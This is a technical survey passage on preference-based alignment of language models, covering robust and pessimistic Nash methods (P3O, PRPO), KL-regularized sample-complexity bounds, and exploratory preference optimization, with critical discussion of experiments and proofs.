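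Another way to allow every opponent is to limit how wrong the preference model can be. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, seek the policy with the best worst case over all opponents and all preference functions within a distance ρ of a nominal one. The distance is the sum of the KL divergences between the two functions' predictions over all pairs of responses. In the example, the nominal model's guess about y₃ would then limit which preferences the worst case can include.

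That limit depends on how good the guess is. The distance weights a pair that annotators never compared the same as one they compared a thousand times. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that experts choose ρ, or that developers derive it from statistical bounds so that the set contains all plausible functions. But with no data on y₃, such a set would again have to allow nearly any margin.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the choice of ρ on 60 artificial three-response cycles in which one comparison was nearly tied. A policy trained for ρ = 0.2 closed 96% of the gap between an ordinary Nash policy's worst case and the best achievable worst case at that radius. A policy trained for ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary policy when the test allowed only small errors in the preference function. They also compared two versions of the robust policy with an ordinary Nash method on summaries of Reddit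 posts, using three outside language models as judges. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of the six tests and 49% in the other. They state that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee.

Developers who can still hire annotators can also extend the coverage. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train one language model to write responses on which an ensemble of preference models agrees, and a second to find alternatives on which the ensemble disagrees. The resulting pairs are candidates for new labels. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of humans, the trained models produced more pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong prediction than the reference models did. Like an ensemble-based penalty, the search misses errors that all ensemble members share.

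### P3O and PRPO

Finding π̂ exactly would require the same impractical search as the version-space algorithm of Ye and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues propose an approximate algorithm, Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), which departs from the lemma in several ways.

P3O first replaces the covered set with a penalty. The opponent π′ pays

β · [(1 − α) · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) + α · KL(π′ ‖ π_data)].

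If the data policy never gives y₃ and α is positive, the penalty for giving y₃ is infinite, and the example works as intended. With a language model as the data policy, the penalty is finite and can be very small. At β = 10⁻⁵, the value used in the experiments, the penalty for always giving a response that has probability 10⁻⁴⁷ under the data policy is only about 0.001, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1. If α is 0, the objective is the same as the unrestricted one.

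The opponent's best reply to π reweights the responses by exp(−p(π, y)/β), where p(π, y) is the policy's win rate against response y. Substituting this reply into the objective leaves the logarithm of an average, and small batches give biased estimates of its gradient. P3O therefore replaces this term with the policy's win rate against π̄, a moving average of the learner's recent versions, or against a mixture of π̄ and the data policy when α is positive. Up to rescaling and a constant, this win rate is an upper bound on the term it replaces, so raising it need not raise the original objective.

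With α = 0, the opponent therefore stops searching for the learner's weaknesses and gives only responses that the learner has recently favoured. This removes the pressure to hedge toward y₃, but it also removes the guarantee, because a different covered policy might beat the learner without appearing in training.

Finally, P3O replaces the set P with a second network. It copies the fitted preference model p̂ and trains the copy, p, against the policy. When α is 0, the objective is

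p(π, π̄) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E over data pairs of KL(p̂ ‖ p),

which the policy tries to raise and the preference model tries to lower. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would push the preference model away from the data.) The last term makes it costly for the preference model to change its predictions on data pairs, but it can cheaply remove an advantage that the data do not support. A smaller λ makes training more pessimistic. Developers have to tune λ, and training two neural networks against each other may not reach the solution of the game.

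A simpler variant, Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO), replaces the adversarial preference model with an adversarial Bradley-Terry reward model. It cannot represent cycles.

### Experiments

Gupta and colleagues first solved small games by brute force. Each game had three responses and a dataset of 500 comparisons, and the data policy produced y₃ between 0% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.1, the pessimistic policy did consistently well against the covered responses when y₃ was rare and weak. When y₃ was strong, a policy without pessimism could do better if the data contained even a few comparisons involving y₃. The test favoured pessimism in one respect, because the researchers used the true preferences to choose the smallest uncertainty set that contained them.

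The language-model experiments covered two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion. For helpful replies in a dialogue, all of the models were versions of PaLM with 8 billion parameters. There were three main baselines:

- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.
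- REINFORCE, which trains the policy to maximize a fitted reward.
- Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that uses a preference model and a moving-average opponent but no pessimism.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives P3O's win rate against each method, using the best checkpoint of each.

| Opponent | Summaries | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, judge told to avoid verbosity |
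|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% | 51% |

P3O's lead on summaries grew with longer training. At the final checkpoints, it beat DPO 72% of the time and Nash-EMA 70% of the time. REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty showed the failure that pessimism is meant to prevent. Its win rate over the reference policy stayed close to 100% according to its own reward model, while Gemini's preference for it steadily fell.

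On helpfulness, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced responses about 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and REINFORCE formatted nearly every response as a list. On summaries, P3O and PRPO settled near the average length of the responses annotators had preferred, while the other methods produced longer ones.

Length makes the win rates hard to interpret. The instructions for judging summaries described an expert who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", which favours P3O regardless of content quality. On helpfulness, changing only the judge's instructions raised P3O's win rate against Nash-EMA from 33% to 59%. The researchers also used Gemini's judgements both to choose each method's settings and best checkpoint and to grade the resulting policies.

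These experiments test pessimism more than they test the restricted opponent. Because the reference and data policies were similar, Gupta and colleagues set α to 0 for the language models, which removed the data policy as a separate part of the opponent. P3O and Nash-EMA both train against a moving average of past policies and differ mainly in that P3O uses an adversarial preference model. The comparisons also involve only a few trained policies, while the lemma concerns the strongest covered opponent.

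It is also unclear how far P3O moved from the reference policy. The main text says that REINFORCE stayed closer to that policy on summaries, but a figure caption says that the pessimistic methods had consistently lower KL divergence. This discrepancy makes it hard to tell whether P3O's results come from pessimism about particular responses or partly from staying near the reference policy. There appears to be no independent test of P3O that could settle the question.

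## 2026: KL regularization without pessimism

P3O combined pessimism with a KL penalty, which left open whether the penalty could do the work alone. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee for a learner that uses the penalty and no pessimism. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Fit ℓ̂ to the comparisons by least squares.
2. Put ℓ̂ in place of ℓ* in the regularized game J and find the equilibrium policy, π̂.

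Zhang and colleagues' learner needs neither a version space nor an uncertainty penalty. Like Ye and colleagues, they assume unilateral coverage and bound the regularized duality gap, but their bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore make the bound ten times smaller instead of about three times smaller.

### Why small errors in ℓ̂ cost so little

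The proof is simplest in a preference game, where both players use the same policy at equilibrium. Consider a single prompt. The best reply to a policy π′ in the regularized game gives each response a with probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · exp(ℓ*(a, π′)/β).

A policy of this form is a softmax in which each response's score is the logarithm of the expression. The regularized minimax winner π* is its own best reply under ℓ*, and π̂ is its own best reply under ℓ̂. Let π† be the best reply to π̂ under ℓ*. The duality gap is then 2J(π†, π̂).

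1. A policy that isn't the best reply loses exactly β times its KL divergence from the best reply. Applying this to π* against π̂, and to π̂ against π*, gives J(π†, π̂) = β · KL(π* ‖ π†) + β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*).
2. If the scores of two softmax policies differ by at most s for every response, their KL divergence is at most s²/2. The policies π* and π† are best replies to π* and π̂. Let d be the sum of |π̂(a) − π*(a)| over all responses. Payoffs against π* and π̂ differ by at most d, so the scores differ by at most d/β and the first term in step 1 is at most d²/(2β).
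3. The softmax formulas also give β · [KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂)] = ℓ̂(π̂, π*) − ℓ*(π̂, π*). Without skew-symmetry, the right-hand side would also contain ℓ̂(π̂, π̂) and ℓ*(π*, π*), but a policy always ties with itself.
4. Let e be the largest value of |ℓ̂(a, π*) − ℓ*(a, π*)| over all responses a. The right-hand side of step 3 is at most d · e, and by Pinsker's inequality the left-hand side is at least βd². So d ≤ e/β, which means that the learned equilibrium is close to the true one.
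5. The first term in step 1 is therefore at most e²/(2β³), and the second is at most d · e, which is at most e²/β. Doubling their sum gives a duality gap of at most (2/β + 1/β³) · e².

The final bound includes only errors on pairs of π* and another response. With many prompts, it uses the average of e² over prompts, which is at most C_uni · ε². Here C_uni is now the average of D² over pairs from π* and an opponent, for the opponent that makes this average largest. With N candidate functions, least squares makes ε² of order log(N/δ)/n, which gives the 1/n rate.

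Zhang and colleagues prove the result for zero-sum games in general, where the two players' policies can differ, and they use looser inequalities. Their factor is 2/β + 10/β³ for each side of the duality gap, so the whole gap is at most

2 · (2/β + 10/β³) · C_uni · ε².

The rate is fast because the loss depends on the square of the error. For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, β is 1, and A beats B by 1/3. If the margin under ℓ̂ is 0.2, the learner gives A 55% of the time instead of 58%, and the regularized gap is 0.0044. Halving the error reduces the gap to 0.0011. Without the penalty, a small error can reverse the policy. If A beats B by a small margin t but B is slightly ahead under ℓ̂, the learner always gives B. Its gap is 2t, which is proportional to the error.

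The proof also shows why the learner doesn't need pessimism. With one decision-maker, single-policy coverage allows large errors on responses that the optimal policy avoids, and pessimism stops the learner from choosing those responses. Here e is a maximum over all responses, and unilateral coverage keeps it small, so the learner can't badly overrate any response against π*.

### Training one policy against itself

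Finding π̂ exactly may be too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that approaches it in T rounds. Both players start at the reference policy. In round t, counting from zero, each player raises the probability of responses that do well under ℓ̂ against the other's current policy:

π_{t+1}(a) is proportional to π_t(a)^(t/(t+2)) · π_ref(a)^(2/(t+2)) · exp(2ℓ̂(a, π_t) / (β(t+2))).

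The first update is the best reply to the reference policy. Later updates put more weight on the previous policy and change it less. In a preference game, the two players make identical updates because they start at the same policy and ℓ̂ is skew-symmetric. A developer can therefore train one policy against itself, as in the method of Swamy and colleagues, without the separate opponent that a pessimistic penalty requires.

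The guarantee applies to the policy from the last round, whereas REBEL's theorem needs a mixture of the policies from all rounds. With the paper's constants, stopping after T rounds adds at most 24/(β√(T+1)) to the duality gap. Guaranteeing that this addition stays below 0.1 takes about 58,000 rounds if β is 1 and 5.8 million if β is 0.1. The guarantee also assumes that every round computes the update exactly for every prompt, while training a language model would approximate it with gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments, so the number of rounds needed in practice is unknown.

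### What the penalty does about missing data

The theorem still requires data that pair π* with every opponent within the reference policy's support. If a supported pair of responses is missing from the data, π* gives one of the two responses, and ℓ* could take any value on that pair, then C_uni is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The penalty does make poor data coverage less harmful in some cases, as measured by the regularized gap. Suppose the data and reference policies both give A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. B always beats A, but ℓ̂ predicts that A always wins. An opponent that always gives B incurs a penalty of 6.9β. If β is 1, the penalty is larger than anything the opponent could gain, and the regularized gap is only 0.003. If β is 0.1, the regularized gap is 0.63. In both cases the learner almost always gives A, so "always B" beats it nearly every time, and the gap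 in actual preferences is 2. A large β therefore makes the error look harmless because it penalizes the opponent that would exploit it, which shrinks the regularized gap.

When the reference policy is also the data policy, the KL penalty provides a guarantee without a separate coverage assumption. Since ℓ lies between −1 and 1, a best reply never makes a response more than e^(2/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. This limit applies to both π̂ and π†, so the change of measure from the all-policy bound gives a regularized gap of at most 2e^(2/β) · ε. This bound is about 15ε when β = 1, but about a billion times ε when β = 0.1, which is too large to be useful. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, under which the likelihood ratio grows only in proportion to 1/β.

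### The price of a small β

A developer who cares about actual preferences needs a bound on the unregularized gap. As in the game of Ye and colleagues, if the regularized gap is g, an opponent π can still beat the learner by up to g/2 + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). For an opponent that always gives response y, the divergence is log(1/π_ref(y)), so doubling gives

unregularized gap ≤ g + 2β · log(1/π_ref(y)),

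where y is the least likely response that counts as an opponent. With several prompts, the logarithm is an average over prompts.

The second term is a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose y has probability e^(−100), which is a negative log-probability of 100 nats. A 200-token response has this probability if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 61%. The bias is then 200β, and keeping it to 0.1 requires β = 0.0005. The table shows how this β affects the other quantities.

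| β | Largest density ratio of a best reply, e^(2/β) | Factor 2/β + 10/β³ | Bias for a response at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 12 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10,020 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 10⁷ | 2 |
| 0.0005 | about 10¹⁷³⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.1 |

The duality gap can't exceed 2, so the first three rows give no guarantee about actual preferences against such a response. In the last row, the bias is acceptable but the factor is very large. With a million candidate functions and δ = 0.01, reducing the regularized gap to 0.1 would take about 30 trillion comparisons even if C_uni were 1, leaving out the constant in the least-squares bound. The smaller constants for preference games reduce this to about 1.5 trillion.

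The pessimistic theorem of Ye and colleagues does much better here because it also holds with β = 0. For an unregularized gap of 0.1, it requires about 940,000 comparisons times its coverage coefficient, with all constants included. The difference grows as the target gap g shrinks. Under the new theorem, β must shrink in proportion to g, so the number of comparisons grows as 1/g⁴, compared with 1/g² with pessimism.

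The new bound isn't always smaller for the regularized gap either. With the same million candidates, equal coverage coefficients and each paper's constants, it drops below the pessimistic bound at about 40,000 · C_uni comparisons if β is 1, and at about 27 billion · C_uni if β is 0.1.

The bias can come close to its full size in a simple case. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives one response and gives another, y, with probability e^(−100), and y beats the common response by 0.0485. With β = 0.0005, the exact regularized winner gives y only about 5% of the time, so its unregularized gap is 0.092. The factor, by contrast, is only an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm, or any other, needs data that grows as 1/β³. The cube appears because step 4 allows the equilibrium to move by e/β and step 2 then lets the opponent respond sharply to that movement.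 In a particular game, both effects may be much smaller.

### The same rate with one decision-maker

With one decision-maker, a learner that keeps pessimism can get the fast rate, a loss of order 1/n, from single-policy coverage. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*) shows this when the learner maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty. Earlier work had required all-policy coverage for that rate, and had obtained only a loss of order 1/√n from single-policy coverage.

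Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty penalty and uses the softmax policy for the result. The loss is of order 1/β times the mean squared error of the pessimistic reward under a policy between the learned one and the optimal one. Because the pessimistic reward never exceeds the true one, moving from the learned policy towards the optimal one shifts probability towards the responses whose rewards the algorithm underestimates most. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the optimal policy, so data that cover that policy are enough to bound the loss. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the 1/n rate, up to logarithmic factors, even with all-policy coverage.

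This argument requires errors of one sign, which a single skew-symmetric preference function can't provide. If ℓ̂ understates A's advantage over B, it overstates B's advantage over A by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues extend their result to comparisons between two responses, but they assume the Bradley-Terry model and leave general preferences out of scope.

### More steps and more players

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the pessimism-free method to games with H steps, which could represent conversations with several turns or a model's use of tools. They state a bound of order 1/n under unilateral coverage. Their theorem also requires, in the notation used here,

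1/β ≤ 1 / (4H² · (1 + β · log(1/α))),

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. Multiplying out gives 1/β + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²), so log(1/α) must be below 1/4. But if the reference policy ever chooses between two actions, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69. As printed, the theorem therefore applies only when the reference policy is deterministic. The learner must stay within its support, so there is then nothing to learn. A different proof might avoid the condition, but the theorem does not yet establish the fast rate for conversations.

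Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, consider m players who choose one action each and whose payoffs need not sum to zero. Again, the learner fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the regularized game. For a preference game, their calculation reduces to

J(π†, π̂) ≤ (1/(2β)) · max over a of (ℓ̂(a, π̂) − ℓ*(a, π̂))².

An error in a player's payoff affects both the value of its current policy and the value of its best alternative. These two effects cancel to first order because the learned policy is already the best reply in the learned game and the players choose independently. The 1/n rate therefore does not require zero-sum payoffs. The cancellation fails if the players' choices are not independent. Chen and Zhang obtain only a 1/√n rate for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a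 shared signal. They consider this weaker kind of equilibrium because computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is intractable in the worst case. Zero-sum preference games avoid this difficulty.

The factor 1/(2β) is much smaller than 1/β³, but the error now involves the learned policy π̂, which the data may cover badly. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by relating π̂ to π*, which introduces a factor of up to 1/β³. Chen and Zhang relate π̂ to the reference policy instead. They assume that the data cover one player's deviation to any policy while every other player follows the reference policy. This condition doesn't depend on the unknown equilibrium, so a developer can examine it before training.

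Chen and Zhang's bound includes a factor of exp(m/β) for payoffs between 0 and 1. For two players on the ℓ scale, this factor is e^(4/β), or about 2 × 10¹⁷ when β = 0.1. The coverage requirement is also still severe, because the coefficient equals the all-policy coefficient C if both responses come from the reference policy.

### What new comparisons can replace

A learner that can request new comparisons doesn't depend entirely on the old data, but *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that how it chooses those comparisons also matters. A common method, iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), samples responses from the current policy, asks for preferences between them and updates the policy. If the reference policy rarely gives a response that would beat the current policy, the current policy may rarely give it either,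 and the learner doesn't discover that it wins.

Nan and colleagues construct a game in which this happens. With n samples in each of T rounds, the gap stays above a constant with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

n(T + 1) ≤ (δ/4) · e^(1/(2β)).

(They use win probabilities, so β on the ℓ scale is twice theirs.) With β = 0.02, INPO can fail at least half the time even with nine billion samples. Collecting data from an improving policy therefore doesn't guarantee coverage.

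Their alternative, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer. In each round, the explorer looks for responses on which the current policy and some alternative policy disagree strongly relative to their disagreement on pairs already collected. The ratio of these disagreements resembles the uncertainty penalty Γ of Ye and colleagues, but the explorer seeks out uncertain responses, whereas a pessimistic learner would penalize them. ENPO then compares the explorer's responses with responses from earlier policies. An added term in the training loss keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

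The theorem for ENPO bounds the total loss over T rounds by a multiple of √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/β, so the average loss shrinks as 1/√T. It assumes that the policy class contains the equilibrium and nearly all of the ideal updates. It replaces the coverage coefficient with one that measures how often new opponents can reveal errors. The learner needs many labels because in each round it must re-estimate how every collected response performs against the current policy. Under the paper's schedule, 100 rounds require about 26 million preference queries. The total number of queries grows as T⁴, so the average loss shrinks only as the inverse eighth root of that number. Nan and colleagues say that they did not try to minimize the number of queries.

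The experiments used a less compute-intensive approximation of the explorer's search and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each. At the default step size, INPO won 53.7% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and the new method won 52.0%, with GPT-4o mini as judge. With a step size eight times as large and β a quarter as large, INPO's win rate fell to 30.2%, below the starting model's 34.8%, while the new method's rose to 58.3%. This pattern fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of the stabilizing term. A reward model supplied the training preferences, so they contained no cycles, and the benchmarks don't measure how the policies perform against their strongest opponents.

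A second algorithm, Bonus-Explorer ENPO, comes closest to the offline theorem of Zhang and colleagues. For each prompt, it searches for the response whose comparison with the current policy is most uncertain. The sum of the regularized gaps over T rounds is at most of order

d · log(TN/δ)/β,

so the average gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. The eluder coefficient d measures how often candidate functions that agree on past comparisons can still disagree on a new one. It depends on the candidate functions and not on which responses an earlier data policy happened to give. New comparisons can therefore replace coverage by the old data. They can't replace generalization, because if the predictions for different pairs are unrelated, d grows with the number of pairs.

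The factor 1/β is also much smaller than the offline factor: at β = 0.0005, it is 2,000 compared with 8 × 10¹⁰. But the gap is still regularized, so the bias of 2β · log(1/π_ref(y)) remains however many comparisons the learner requests. The algorithm must also solve each learned game exactly and search over every possible response, which isn't possible with a language model.
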